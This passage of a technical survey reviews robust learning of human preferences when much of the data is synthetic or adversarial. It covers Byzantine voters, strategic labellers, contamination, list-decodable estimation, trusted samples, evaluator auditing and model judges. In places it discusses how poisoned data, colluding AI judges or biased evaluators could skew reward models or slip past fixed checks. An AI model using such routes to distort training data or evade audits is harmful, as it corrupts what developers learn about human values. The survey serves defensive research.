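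Rank Centrality, a popular algorithm, does badly here. It uses the comparisons to build a random walk that tends to move towards preferred items, and scores each item by how much time the walk spends there. Datar and colleagues prove that even a small constant fraction of Byzantine voters can keep its error from going to zero by always voting against the better item. In a simulation with 200 items, its ranking had almost no correlation with the true one when about 30% of voters did this.

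Their own algorithm removes suspicious voters before computing the ranking. Each voter in a group compares one item with the same set of others. The algorithm adds up each voter's answers in many different combinations and compares every total with the median across voters. If too many voters are far from the median on the same combination, it drops those voters. The error goes to zero as the numbers of items and comparisons grow, provided the Byzantine share is below one half by some fixed margin.

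Their proof that no algorithm works when half the voters are Byzantine swaps the groups again. In one world, the honest voters follow one set of scores and the Byzantine voters follow another. In the other world, the roles are reversed, but the votes look the same. An algorithm that succeeds more than half of the time in each world must therefore sometimes return scores that are close to both sets, and no such scores exist if the sets are far enough apart. The proof doesn't use equivariance or arbitrarily large errors, so restricting the scores to a fixed range doesn't remove the limit for rankings.

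The positive result is harder to use in practice. With the thresholds from the proof, the filter would not remove any voters unless there were more than 10²¹ items, so the researchers loosened the thresholds for their simulations. In those simulations, the faster version of the algorithm had about half the error of Rank Centrality against voters who all followed one fixed random order, the most damaging strategy they tried against it. The algorithm also has to know which votes came from the same voter. Datar and colleagues found that most real datasets lack such labels, and scraped web text has the same problem. The relevant h is also the share of voters, so one language model with a thousand accounts would count as a thousand voters.

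Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider labellers who exaggerate their real preferences to get their way. One of their examples has two labellers and two features. Ann cares only about the first feature and Ben only about the second (the names are added here). Answer A has half a unit of each feature, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75. But if Ann pretends to dislike the second feature as much as Ben likes it, their reports on that feature cancel out and B wins. Ann's value then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

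In the worst case, a single labeller can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method that never lets a labeller gain by lying can also do badly. With k labellers, it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which such a method must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed options.

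Their compromise is to fit a separate reward model to each labeller and take the median of each parameter, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty. Labellers can then gain only a little by lying, and the gain shrinks as each supplies more comparisons. With many labellers and enough data from each, the result approaches the best one. This requires the strong assumption that the AI system can vary each feature independently within a fixed range. In the example above, the developer would need more answers to offer than A and B.

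The paper doesn't state a limit of one half, but its use of the median implies one. If more than half of the labellers have a parameter within some range, the median lies in that range too, whatever the others report. If AI judges are the majority, they can move the median anywhere. Kleine Buening and colleagues also have a different goal from a developer who wants to learn human values. They count every labeller's true preferences towards the total welfare, including those of a labeller who lies. The developer would give an AI judge's preferences no weight, and a guarantee that the judge reports them honestly doesn't achieve that.

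### Producing valid text from a contaminated stream

A language model can produce text without estimating anything about the people who wrote its training data. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) studies how much contamination this easier task can tolerate. In the paper's setting, a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary picks a target language from a known list, which may be infinite, and reveals strings one at a time. After each one, the learner must produce a new string. It succeeds if, from some point on, all of its strings belong to the target, and it doesn't have to identify which language the target is. Earlier work showed that success is possible for every such list when the data is clean.

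Mehrotra and colleagues prove that generation remains possible for every list of languages if the contaminated fraction of the stream tends to zero, even if the adversary inserts infinitely many wrong strings and leaves out infinitely many right ones. Their algorithm gives each language on the list a tolerance for strings outside it, starting at 1/4 for the first language and halving for each one after. It demotes a language whenever the share of observed strings outside it exceeds its tolerance. The target eventually stops losing rank because its contamination tends to zero. The tolerances add up to one half, so the languages that settle at or above the target's rank have at least half of the observed strings in common. The learner can therefore always find a new string that belongs to all of them, including the target.

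If the contaminated fraction stays constant, the guarantee no longer covers every list. The simplest failure involves two languages with no string in common, where the adversary alternates between strings from one and strings from the other. Half of the stream is then wrong whichever language is the target, and the learner can never tell which one it is. This pair is safe at any constant rate below one half. Every string lies outside at least one of the languages, so the two contamination rates add up to at least 1 and can't both be below one half.

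When the list of possible languages is longer, a much smaller share of text from outside the target can make the learner fail. For example, ten languages could each consist of the whole numbers except those that end in one particular digit. If the stream is 1, 2, 3 and so on, about 10% of it lies outside each language. Any of the ten could be the target, but no number belongs to all of them, so the learner has no safe output. It fails at any constant rate above 10%, so it can fail even when h is almost 0.9. With a hundred languages, each leaving out the numbers that end in one particular pair of digits, any constant rate above 1% would be enough.

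Mehrotra and colleagues also consider streams in which a constant fraction of the strings, up to c, can lie outside the target language. They prove that a list of languages is learnable in this setting exactly when every finite group of languages on the list that could all be the target for the same stream has infinitely many strings in common. The learner can then keep to those shared strings. Every list of fewer than 1/c languages meets this condition. For text about values, the analogy would be a model that produces only statements acceptable under every moral outlook the data might have come from. It could do so indefinitely, but it would have little to contribute where those outlooks disagree.

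Contamination disrupts breadth more easily than validity. A learner could meet the basic requirement in English by endlessly producing "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on. When Mehrotra and colleagues also require the output to cover a positive fraction of the target language, the task becomes impossible for some lists, even if the contaminated fraction tends to zero. Coverage becomes possible again if the adversary can't present difficult strings much earlier than easy ones, though the contaminated fraction must still tend to zero.

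These results show that a human majority isn't always enough. It guarantees an approximate answer with the median, but a learner that must eventually stop making mistakes altogether may need the contamination to disappear. The results don't imply that models trained on today's web must fail. They assume the most hostile possible adversary, and a single list that defeats every learner is enough to prove impossibility. Mehrotra and colleagues leave open what happens under a less strict standard, where the learner may make mistakes at a rate that falls to zero.

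### What clean behaviour leaves undetermined

*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that even perfectly clean data would not settle what people value. What a person does depends on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions, but an observer sees only the actions. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and succeeded. Any behaviour is fully consistent with the person being perfectly rational and wanting exactly what happened, being perfectly irrational and wanting the opposite, or having no wants and acting on reflex.

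Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't work here, because these absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one that fits. They argued that a realistic account of what people want and how they err is probably more complicated.

The Bradley–Terry model has the same gap. Let β stand for how reliably people choose what they value, so that the chance of choosing A over B is

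1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

People choose A over B 73% of the time if β is 1 and A is worth one point more, but also if β is −1 and B is worth one point more. Reward models are trained with β set to 1, which avoids the problem by assuming that people tend to choose what they value, an assumption that no number of comparisons could test.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that developers need to add assumptions about how behaviour relates to values, which observation alone can't supply. Most people would readily accept some of these assumptions, such as that chess players usually want to win. Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because their answers are also behaviour, and taking them at face value is another assumption.

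In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether modest assumptions are enough to learn an agent's biases. They simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and trained a neural network to learn how the agents planned. This required assuming either that the agents' goals were known in some tasks or that the agents were close to rational. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network modeled planning imprecisely, which reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it.

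The two problems need different remedies. A trusted sample can show which of two clusters people wrote, but not whether people choose what they value, because the sample is just more human behaviour.

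## Proofs that a short list of candidate answers can survive

A learner that can't identify which of several clusters of text was written by people can still report all of them. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate, and someone else chooses among them.

The idea comes from coding theory, where the receiver of a badly garbled message lists every message the sender could have meant. Balcan, Blum and Vempala's *Clustering via Similarity Functions*, first presented in 2008, applies it to sorting data into groups. One of its examples is a collection of documents on tennis, soccer, AI and theoretical computer science. Someone who wants three groups might merge the two sports or the two branches of computing, and the similarities between documents don't determine which. Some of the paper's algorithms therefore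 give the user a list of groupings to choose from, and others give a tree that contains all of them.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extended the approach to data that is mostly arbitrary. For averages, its algorithm returns on the order of 1/h candidates, at least one of which is close to the human average. Once h reaches 0.51, one candidate is enough.

This works because synthetic data can't move the average far without making the data more spread out. If the human average lies a distance D from the average of all the data, the gap adds at least h·D² to the variance. So if the data has a standard deviation of at most s in every direction, the human average is at most s/√h from the overall average, or 3.2s when h = 0.1. Synthetic data that moves the average further makes the data noticeably more spread out, and the learner can then split it into clusters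 and list each one.

### Why the list needs about 1/h entries

Fake clusters that copy the human one left the learner with five possible worlds at h = 0.2. At h = 0.1 there can be ten possible worlds, so the list of candidate answers needs at least ten entries.

*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) gives a brief version of the proof that the list can be short when the data is normally distributed. Every plausible candidate must have a cluster around it that makes up a fraction h of the data. If the candidates are far enough apart, at least half of each cluster lies closer to its own candidate than to any other. These halves don't overlap, and each contains at least h/2 of the data, so there can be at most 2/h candidates, or 20 when h = 0.1.

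However, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) prove in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* that a short list has to be inaccurate. If we know only that the standard deviation of human answers is at most σ in every direction, the error must be of order σ/√h for any list whose length depends only on h.

For example, suppose a survey has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 10% of all respondents say yes to each one, independently of their other answers. If h = 0.1, the human respondents could be exactly those who said yes to question 1, or exactly those who said yes to question 2, and so on. The data fits all 1,000 possibilities equally well. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the human average would be 1 on the question that picks out the group and 0.1 on every other question. Answers to each of those other questions have a standard deviation of 0.3, so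 any two of the possible averages are 4.2 standard deviations apart. One list entry can't be within 2.1 standard deviations of both, so a list with fewer than 1,000 entries must miss at least one possible human average by at least 2.1 standard deviations.

### How an algorithm builds the list

The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues runs in polynomial time but is too slow to be practical. Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard (2020), in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering*, describe a faster one, which repeatedly removes or splits off suspicious points. After rescaling the data so that σ = 1, it works like this:

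1. Give every point a weight of 1, and find the direction in which the weighted data varies most.
2. Line up the points along that direction, and mark the interval that leaves out h/8 of the weight at each end. The human average must lie in or near this interval, because otherwise too many human points would be outside it.
3. If the variance along the line is below a fixed multiple of log²(2/h), stop and add the weighted average to the list.
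4. If the variance is larger, but comes mostly from points far outside the interval, reduce each point's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the interval. The farthest point drops to zero. Return to the first step.
5. If the points in and around the interval are themselves widely spread, cut the data into two overlapping sets and run the procedure on each.
6. Abandon any set whose remaining weight is less than h/2 of the original total.

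The two sets in the fifth step overlap because a cut without overlap might split the human cluster. With a wide overlap, at least one of the sets keeps nearly all the human points, and the proof follows such a set at each split. Along that path, a representative group of human points loses weight far more slowly than the data as a whole (about a hundredth as fast, in percentage terms, when h = 0.1), and it still has at least three quarters of its weight when the procedure stops.

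Suppose there are 1,000 scores, with 100 human ones near 0 and 450 synthetic ones near each of −1,000 and 1,000. One possible cut puts the scores above 100 in one set and those below 900 in the other. The human scores stay in the lower set, and a further cut separates them from the scores near −1,000. The list is then −1,000, 0 and 1,000. The synthetic scores can't remove the human answer from the list, even though they outnumber the human scores nine to one.

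To keep repeated splitting from producing a huge number of sets, the algorithm accepts a cut only if the squared weights of the two new sets add up to no more than the squared weight of the old one. Since every surviving set has at least h/2 of the original weight, there can be at most 4/h² of them, or 400 when h = 0.1. A final clean-up reduces the list to on the order of 1/h sets.

The guarantee depends on two numbers that the developer must supply, a limit on σ and a lower bound on h. Setting the bound on h too low makes the list longer and the guaranteed error larger, but setting it too high is worse because the algorithm may discard the human cluster. For example, if the developer enters 0.25 when h is really 0.1, the algorithm abandons any set with less than 12.5% of the data. Detectors give a usable bound on h for web pages but not for preference comparisons. If the spread is also unknown,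 the developer must estimate it too, and *List-Decodable Covariance Estimation* (2022) gives the first polynomial-time method for doing so when most of the data is bad.

### What an error of three standard deviations means

At h = 0.1, σ/√h is 3.2σ. Logarithmic factors raise this to about 5.5σ in Charikar and colleagues' guarantee and 7.3σ in the guarantee for the multi-filtering algorithm. Both guarantees also contain unspecified constants.

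If σ is the spread of human opinion on one question, this guarantee is useless. When opinions are normally distributed, a position 3.2 standard deviations from the average is more extreme than 99.9% of people's positions. Even without any data, ten evenly spaced guesses on a scale from 1 to 7 would always include one within 0.3 of the human average.

The guarantee becomes valuable when there are many questions, because neither the length of the list nor the error grows with their number. Listing every combination of ten guesses on each of 100 questions would take 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Suppose opinions on each question have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and are independent of opinions on the others. An error of 3.2σ is then a straight-line distance of 4.7 points across all 100 questions, or less than half a point per question if spread evenly. A typical person is 15 points from the average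 by the same measure, so the best candidate would represent people as a whole much better than a typical person does.

Opinions are rarely independent, though. People who agree about one political question tend to agree about others, and σ has to be large enough for the direction in which people disagree most. If the answers to every pair of the 100 questions had a correlation of 0.2, σ would rise from 1.5 to 6.8 points and the error to about 22. The typical person would still be only 15 points from the average. A developer could then do better by using the answers of 30 randomly chosen respondents as the list. There is a 96% chance that at least one of them is human, and that person's answers would typically be closer to the human average than the theorem guarantees.

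Stronger assumptions about human opinion reduce the error. If the human data is normal with a known spread, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that the best achievable error is of order √log(1/h), or about 1.5 standard deviations at h = 0.1. Getting close to this error requires an algorithm whose running time grows rapidly as h falls, and they give evidence that no algorithm can do it much faster.

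A longer list can reduce the error further. Chen and colleagues proved in November 2025 that, for normal data with the same known spread in every direction, reaching an error of ε standard deviations takes a list whose length is of order

exp(log²(1/h) / ε²)

with an unspecified constant in the exponent. They also proved that no shorter list will do. If the constant were 1, then at h = 0.1 an error of one standard deviation would need about 200 candidates, half a standard deviation about 1.6 billion, and a tenth of one about 10²³⁰. These numbers don't depend on how many questions there are, which is the surprising part of the result. But for a mostly synthetic dataset, an accurate list is likely to be far too long for anyone to read.

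### Learning a rule instead of an average

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it needs a rule that connects an answer's features to its score. The simplest version of this problem is linear regression. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) gave one of the first two polynomial-time algorithms for linear regression when only a minority fraction h of the examples is reliable and the rest are arbitrary. The algorithm returns on the order of 1/h rules. For d normally distributed features, its running time is d/h raised to a power of order 1/h⁸. At h = 0.1 that power is around 100 million, so the algorithm is too slow to use in practice, even though its running time is polynomial in d for fixed h.

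The difficulty is mostly computational. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, show that about d/h³ examples contain enough information if computing time doesn't matter. The best possible error is then roughly σ/h, where σ is now the noise in people's scores instead of the spread of their opinions. They also prove a lower bound for algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data, a class that includes many standard methods. The resources these algorithms need must grow at least as fast as d raised to a power of order 1/√h, or about 3 at h = 0.1. This power is far below 100 million, so a much faster algorithm could still exist.

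Karmalkar and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited computing power, a short list can be impossible when the features are yes-or-no, such as whether an answer is polite or whether it cites a source. A simple example has 1,000 features, each present in a random half of the answers, and verdicts that are coin flips. Each feature matches half of the verdicts, and those matching examples could have come from people who approve of an answer whenever that feature is present. So at h = 0.5 there are 1,000 different possible human rules, and the list must cover every one. Karmalkar and colleagues recover a short list for such features only by assuming that every feature has an equally large influence on the score.

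The guarantees are no better for preference comparisons. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model with linear scores is a form of logistic regression, and Charikar and colleagues note that their general bound is close to meaningless in a simple logistic example. The bound limits the excess loss to a multiple of 1/√h, which is 3.2 at h = 0.1, but a model that gives both options in every comparison equal probability has a loss of only 0.69. The most encouraging list results therefore apply to estimating averages, and the guarantees are weakest for the kind of learning that reward models depend on.

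### When people disagree and models don't

The algorithms for estimating averages treat human data as one cluster of limited width. Real opinions may instead form a wide cluster or several separate ones, while the output of a single language model may be much more uniform.

Suppose 10% of the answers are human, with a standard deviation of σ, and the other 90% come from one model and sit almost on a single point 3σ from the human average. The combined data then has a standard deviation of about 0.95σ, slightly less than that of the human answers alone, so a spread test that accepts the human answers must also accept the combined data. The algorithm would return one candidate, 2.7σ from the human average. This is within its guarantee, so data this distorted can still count as "resembling" human data. The algorithm would separate the model's answers if they were a hundred times further away.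 When human opinion varies more, a uniform majority can sit further from the human average without being separated.

A smaller σ creates a different problem if people fall into groups. Suppose the human tenth consists of five camps, each with 2% of the data and far from the others. If σ is the spread within one camp and h is 0.1, the algorithm abandons any set with less than 5% of the data, so it could discard all five camps and return only synthetic candidates. A σ large enough to cover all five would restore the guarantee, but only for their average, which may be a position nobody holds.

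Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, look for a separate answer for each group. If there are k groups and the smallest makes up a fraction w of the data, the list must have at least

k + (1 − h)/w

entries. The five camps would need 50. If the human tenth were instead split into groups of 6%, 3% and 1%, the list would need 93 entries, almost all of them because of the smallest group.

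Their algorithm comes close to this minimum when the groups are far enough apart. Including small groups only slightly reduces accuracy for the large ones. If each group is normally distributed with the same known spread, the error is of order 1.7 standard deviations for the 6% group and 2.1 for the 1% group, ignoring constant factors. Earlier methods would have given every group the larger error.

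The developer has to set a minimum group size for the algorithm. Smaller groups get no guarantee, so this is partly a moral choice about whose views to represent. When most of the data is synthetic, halving the minimum also roughly doubles the number of fake groups that could meet it.

### Text that people and models wrote together

All these results assume that some fraction of the data is completely clean. Text that a person wrote and a model revised may contain no clean examples. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) studies a comparable case, in which random errors affect the features of every example but the labels remain correct.

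Lists can become extremely long even though no adversary chooses these errors. Suppose people approve of honest answers, and honest answers are also polite 90% of the time. If revision garbles the signs of honesty in 10% of cases and leaves the signs of politeness intact, then both recorded features match true honesty 90% of the time. The data would look the same if people cared about politeness and revision had garbled the signs of politeness instead. With 20 such pairs of features, there are about a million combinations of what people might care about. Some are similar enough to share a list entry, but Cheraghchi and colleagues prove that for several common kinds of rule, the shortest adequate list still grows exponentially with the number of relevant features. They find an efficient method for rules that require a few features to be present together, provided the features are sufficiently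 independent.

It is unclear how well this describes AI editing. Spelling corrections do not matter here, but a model that softens every criticism makes systematic errors rather than random ones.

### Acting on ten candidates

Suppose a system has ten candidate value functions, one of them close to human values, and no way to tell which. It can't treat each as having a one-in-ten chance of being right, because the guarantee doesn't assign probabilities to the candidates. Averaging them gives the one close to human values a weight of a tenth, about the weight people had in the original data. In a majority vote, the other nine can outvote it, and choosing the candidate supported by the most data favours whichever model wrote the most text.

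A more cautious system would act only when all ten candidates approve. The human candidate is one of the ten, so people would find the action acceptable except where that candidate is wrong about human values. Mehrotra and colleagues' text generator uses the same principle, producing only strings that all the remaining languages share. For values, this could work reasonably well if the synthetic candidates came from ordinary models, since most of them would presumably reject fraud and approve of helping someone fix a spreadsheet.

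If the system acts only when every candidate approves, anyone who controls a tenth of the data can make it do nothing by adding a candidate that rejects every useful action. Choosing the action with the best worst-case score doesn't solve this. Suppose nine candidates score a plan at 9 out of 10 and inaction at 5, and a single fake candidate scores the plan at 1 and inaction at 5. The plan's worst score is then 1 and inaction's is 5, so the system chooses inaction.

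The list is more useful to a system that can ask people questions. The system needs to ask only where the candidates differ. If ten candidates split five to five on a question, one reliable human answer would eliminate half of them. Four such answers could reduce the ten to one, if each question split the remaining list about evenly and people agreed on the answers.

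## Proofs and tests with a small trusted human sample

People rarely agree on every answer, so choosing safely among ten candidates takes more than four human answers, but still fairly few. Charikar and colleagues call this setting the semi-verified model. The learner has a large dataset with human share h, in which everything else is arbitrary, and a trusted sample, which is a small set of data known to come from the people whose values the developer wants to learn.

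### How many trusted answers it takes

Charikar and colleagues expect a learner choosing among m candidates to need a number of trusted answers proportional to log m. Suppose one candidate correctly predicts 70% of people's answers to random yes-or-no questions, every other candidate predicts 50%, and the learner keeps the one with the most correct predictions. The chance that a given wrong candidate matches or beats the accurate one shrinks exponentially with the number of answers, so doubling the number of candidates requires only about 35 more answers. By a standard bound, 260 answers give a 95% chance of choosing correctly from ten candidates, and about 500 are enough for a thousand candidates and 840 for a million.

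However, the chosen candidate is only as accurate as the best one on the list, which may be 3.2σ from the human average when h = 0.1. The trusted people could also answer the questions themselves. If k people answer d questions, their average is typically within σ√(d/k) of the human average, which matches the list's error of σ/√h when k = h·d. For 100 questions and h = 0.1, that is ten people. Leaving constants aside, a developer with more than ten trusted people would do better to average their answers and ignore the large dataset. The large dataset becomes valuable when there are far more questions than the trusted people could cover. With 100,000 questions, matching the list would take 10,000 people.

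For a single question on a fixed scale, the large dataset may add almost nothing. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) study data in which each point has its own known probability of corruption, a setting that includes the semi-verified model. They prove that an estimator can discard every point above some corruption threshold and still have an error within a constant factor of the best possible. In the semi-verified case, the squared error is proportional to 1/k if the estimator uses only the k trusted answers, and to at least (1 − h)² if it uses everything. At h = 0.2, (1 − h)² is 0.64, while two trusted answers are enough to bring 1/k down to 0.5. Even at h = 0.9, a hundred trusted answers are about as good as any number of others. These are worst-case results, and ordinary synthetic data can be more useful.

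### Finding reliable raters in a dishonest crowd

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a manager who wants to find the best items in a huge collection. Workers rate randomly assigned items from 0 to 1, and the manager also rates a few. A fraction h of the workers are reliable, meaning their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The other workers may collude, and they know exactly how the reliable workers behave.

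Two workers who each rate a small part of the collection will probably have no items in common, so the manager can't find the reliable group by comparing workers in pairs. The algorithm fills in the missing ratings instead:

1. Make a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item. Enter the ratings received and put zero everywhere else.
2. Build a second table that marks each worker's likely favourites. Make the marks fit the recorded ratings as well as possible, while limiting both the total marks in each row and the complexity of the whole table.
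3. Have the manager rate some random items after all the workers have finished.
4. Score each row by the manager's ratings of the items marked in it. Average the best rows, taking as many as there are reliable workers.
5. Turn that average into a definite set of items by random rounding, and repeat the rounding until the set does well on a second batch of the manager's ratings.

Limiting the table's complexity makes it possible to fill its gaps. Reliable workers have the same favourites, so their rows in the complete table would be identical and form a block of rank 1, meaning that it repeats a single pattern. Searching for low-rank tables directly is hard, so the algorithm limits the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which tends to keep the rank low. Without the separate limit on marks per row, a spammer who gave top ratings to a random half of the items would have more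 influence than an honest worker who rated only a tenth of them highly.

When the fraction h of reliable workers is below one half, the colluders can copy the reliable workers' behaviour with the items shuffled, and only the manager's own ratings can distinguish the two groups. The manager needs only a few ratings, because at most 1/h separate groups can be as large as the reliable one. The manager rates last so that the colluders can't adapt to those ratings.

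If the manager wants the top fraction β of items and will accept an average quality ε below the true best, the numbers of ratings required are of order

1 / (β·h³·ε⁴) per worker, and log(1/(h·β·ε)) / (β·ε²) from the manager

For h = 0.1, the top tenth of items and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 10⁸ ratings per worker and about 7,000 from the manager, ignoring constant factors. Neither number grows with the collection, so 7,000 manager ratings would be enough even for a billion items. But a worker rating one item per second without a break would need more than three years to reach 10⁸. The formula also assumes as many workers as items, and with fewer workers, each must rate more.

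The manager's share of the work is close to the minimum. The workers' share may not be, and Steinhardt and colleagues suggest a formula that might be provable and would reduce it from 10⁸ to about 2,300. Reliable workers can also be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order. If they match a manager's yes-or-no verdicts only 60% of the time, the error bound triples.

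The method in *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) needs far less from each worker. Suppose a company wants to know what its student customers think, but its large customer survey doesn't record who is a student. Each customer in the survey answered r random yes-or-no questions. If all students would give the same answers, a fixed number of answers from known students is enough to recover nearly all of those answers, as long as h, here the students' share, is above 1/2ʳ. At h = 0.1, four questions per customer would be enough.

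The proof works by ruling out combinations of answers. Four questions have 16 possible combinations, and the students' combination must make up at least 10% of the responses. At least one combination makes up no more than a sixteenth, or 6.25%, so it can't be theirs. Doing this for every set of four questions leaves only a limited number of substantially different answer sheets, and the known students' answers show which one is right. However, the survey must contain enough responses to every set of four, which for 1,000 questions requires on the order of 10¹² customers.

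A developer can also use trusted answers to expel workers who answer incorrectly. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) use the level of agreement among workers to decide when a trusted answer is needed. Suppose, for simplicity, that a fifth of the workers are honest and never make mistakes. If more than 80% of the crowd agrees on an answer, the majority must include honest workers, so it is right. If 80% or fewer agree, at least a fifth of the crowd is wrong whichever side is correct, and one trusted answer identifies them. Expelling them raises the honest share from a fifth to at least a quarter. Further rounds raise it to at least a third, then a half, and finally the whole crowd, so four trusted answers are always enough.

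Zeng and Shen's full result allows honest workers to make mistakes, but only at a rate below h/16, which is 1.25% at h = 0.2. That rate is plausible for factual questions, but people disagree about values much more often. Zeng and Shen also prove a version that replaces most of the labels with pairwise comparisons.

### Auditing evaluators with fixed checks

Trusted information can also come from a rule instead of a person. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called Epistemic Source Alignment for an agent that learns from several evaluators' rewards. The agent starts with equal trust in all of them and learns from the trust-weighted average. On a random tenth of its steps, it also consults a fixed check, such as a safety rule. It then multiplies each evaluator's weight by

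e^(−η × gap)

where the gap is the difference between the evaluator's reward and the check's value, and η sets how quickly trust changes. Ghasemi and Crowley tested this in three simulations in which 80% of the evaluators were biased.

| Simulation | What the biased evaluators did | Ordinary methods | Epistemic Source Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a goal and lava | Praised a worthless "candy" square and played down the lava | Went for the candy, with mean or median rewards | Learned the safe route |
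| One-legged hopping robot | Penalised movement | Stood still | Hopped about as well as an agent trained on the true reward |
| Repeated choice among ten options | Rewarded the wrong options | Losses kept growing at a steady rate | Losses levelled off |

The ordinary methods in the last simulation included Dawid–Skene, a standard algorithm that judges evaluators by how well they agree with one another. When Ghasemi and Crowley varied the share of biased evaluators, Dawid–Skene did very well at 20%, below the one-half limit, and failed at 60%, above it. Their own method still worked at 60% and 80%. At 100%, with no honest evaluators left, every method failed.

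These results depend on honest evaluators agreeing better with the checks than biased ones do. The grid simulation easily meets this condition. Stepping into lava has a true reward of −50, but biased evaluators report −1. With a gap of 49 and η = 0.5, a single check reduces their weight by a factor of more than 40 billion relative to an honest evaluator's. If the biased evaluators instead reported the lava correctly and lied only about the candy, which the safety rule doesn't cover, they would pass every check and keep 80% of the weight. The agent would then still go for the candy.

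Ghasemi and Crowley prove that an evaluator can't keep its influence while lying by much more than the noise in the checks. The proof assumes that the check is an unbiased estimate of the true reward, so there is no topic on which an evaluator can lie unobserved. The robot experiment has the same advantage, because its check is the true reward itself, according to the paper's list of settings. Over 50,000 steps, the agent would have seen the true reward about 5,000 times. The experiment therefore shows that occasional access to the right answer can expose a dishonest majority, but not that a simple rule can.

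For AI judges, the assumption could even be backwards. Suppose the checks are factual questions, and AI judges' answers are off by 0.1 on average and people's by 0.3. With η = 0.5, a hundred checks would multiply an AI judge's weight relative to a person's by about 22,000, even if the two had quite different values. The checks need to cover questions on which human and AI values differ, and a developer who could write those checks would already know a lot about human values.

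### Correcting model labels with human ones

If the developer knows which labels came from people, they don't need to search for the human group. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few human labels to estimate a model's average error and then subtracts that error from the model's average. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers an average score of 5.2. People also score 500 of those answers, chosen at random, and give them an average of 4.4, while the model gives the same 500 an average of 5.0. The model is therefore about 0.6 too high, and the corrected estimate is 5.2 − 0.6 = 4.6.

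The same calculation can start from the human average. The model's scores suggest that the 500 answers were slightly worse than usual, since they average 5.0 instead of 5.2, so the estimate moves up from 4.4 by

λ × (5.2 − 5.0)

With λ = 1 this gives 4.6 again. The model can overestimate by a lot without biasing the result, because a constant error cancels out. Only about 0.5% of the data in this example is human, but the estimate is right on average because the developer knows which data that is.

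The gain in precision depends on how closely the model's scores follow people's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the formula for the best choice of λ. If ρ is the correlation between human and model scores, and there are unlimited model scores, the human sample effectively grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation ρ | Growth with unlimited model labels | With ten model labels per human label |
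|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 3.79 |

At a correlation of 0.9, 500 human scores combined with model scores are as informative as about 2,600 human scores alone. Unless the correlation is perfect, this gain has a limit, however many model labels the developer buys. A poor choice of λ can make the estimate less precise than one from the human scores alone. If human and model scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.3, setting λ to 1 is equivalent to discarding more than a quarter of the human sample.

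### The limit on model judges

Developers often want to evaluate a new model that is at least as good as the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that, in this case, no unbiased method can do better than doubling the human sample would. The result covers yes-or-no scores on randomly sampled items. It applies when the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than people approve of the new model's answers.

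For example, suppose people approve of 90 answers out of 100. A judge that rejects all ten bad answers, but also ten good ones, agrees with people 90% of the time, yet half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and people's is 0.44, so using the judge is equivalent to having a human sample 1.8 times as large. A judge that made half as many mistakes as the model could raise the limit to a factor of four.

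High agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge is useful. If people approve 90% of the answers, a judge that approves a random 90% would agree with them 82% of the time and have the right average, but its correlation with them would be zero. Uncorrected scores can also misrank models. A judge with 85% agreement could score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low, which could reverse the order of two models up to 30 points apart.

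Dorner and colleagues measured the possible gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no scores, the gain was below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Those models are now old, but the theorem concerns only how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, and both judges and evaluated models have improved.

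Dorner and colleagues note several ways around the limit, such as using a specialised judge or choosing a task where judging is much easier than doing. The second may apply to some questions of value, since one model might detect a cruel reply more reliably than another avoids writing one. But if people already approve of 95% of a model's replies, the judge must agree with them more than 95% of the time for a gain above two to be possible.

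### Tests on opinion surveys

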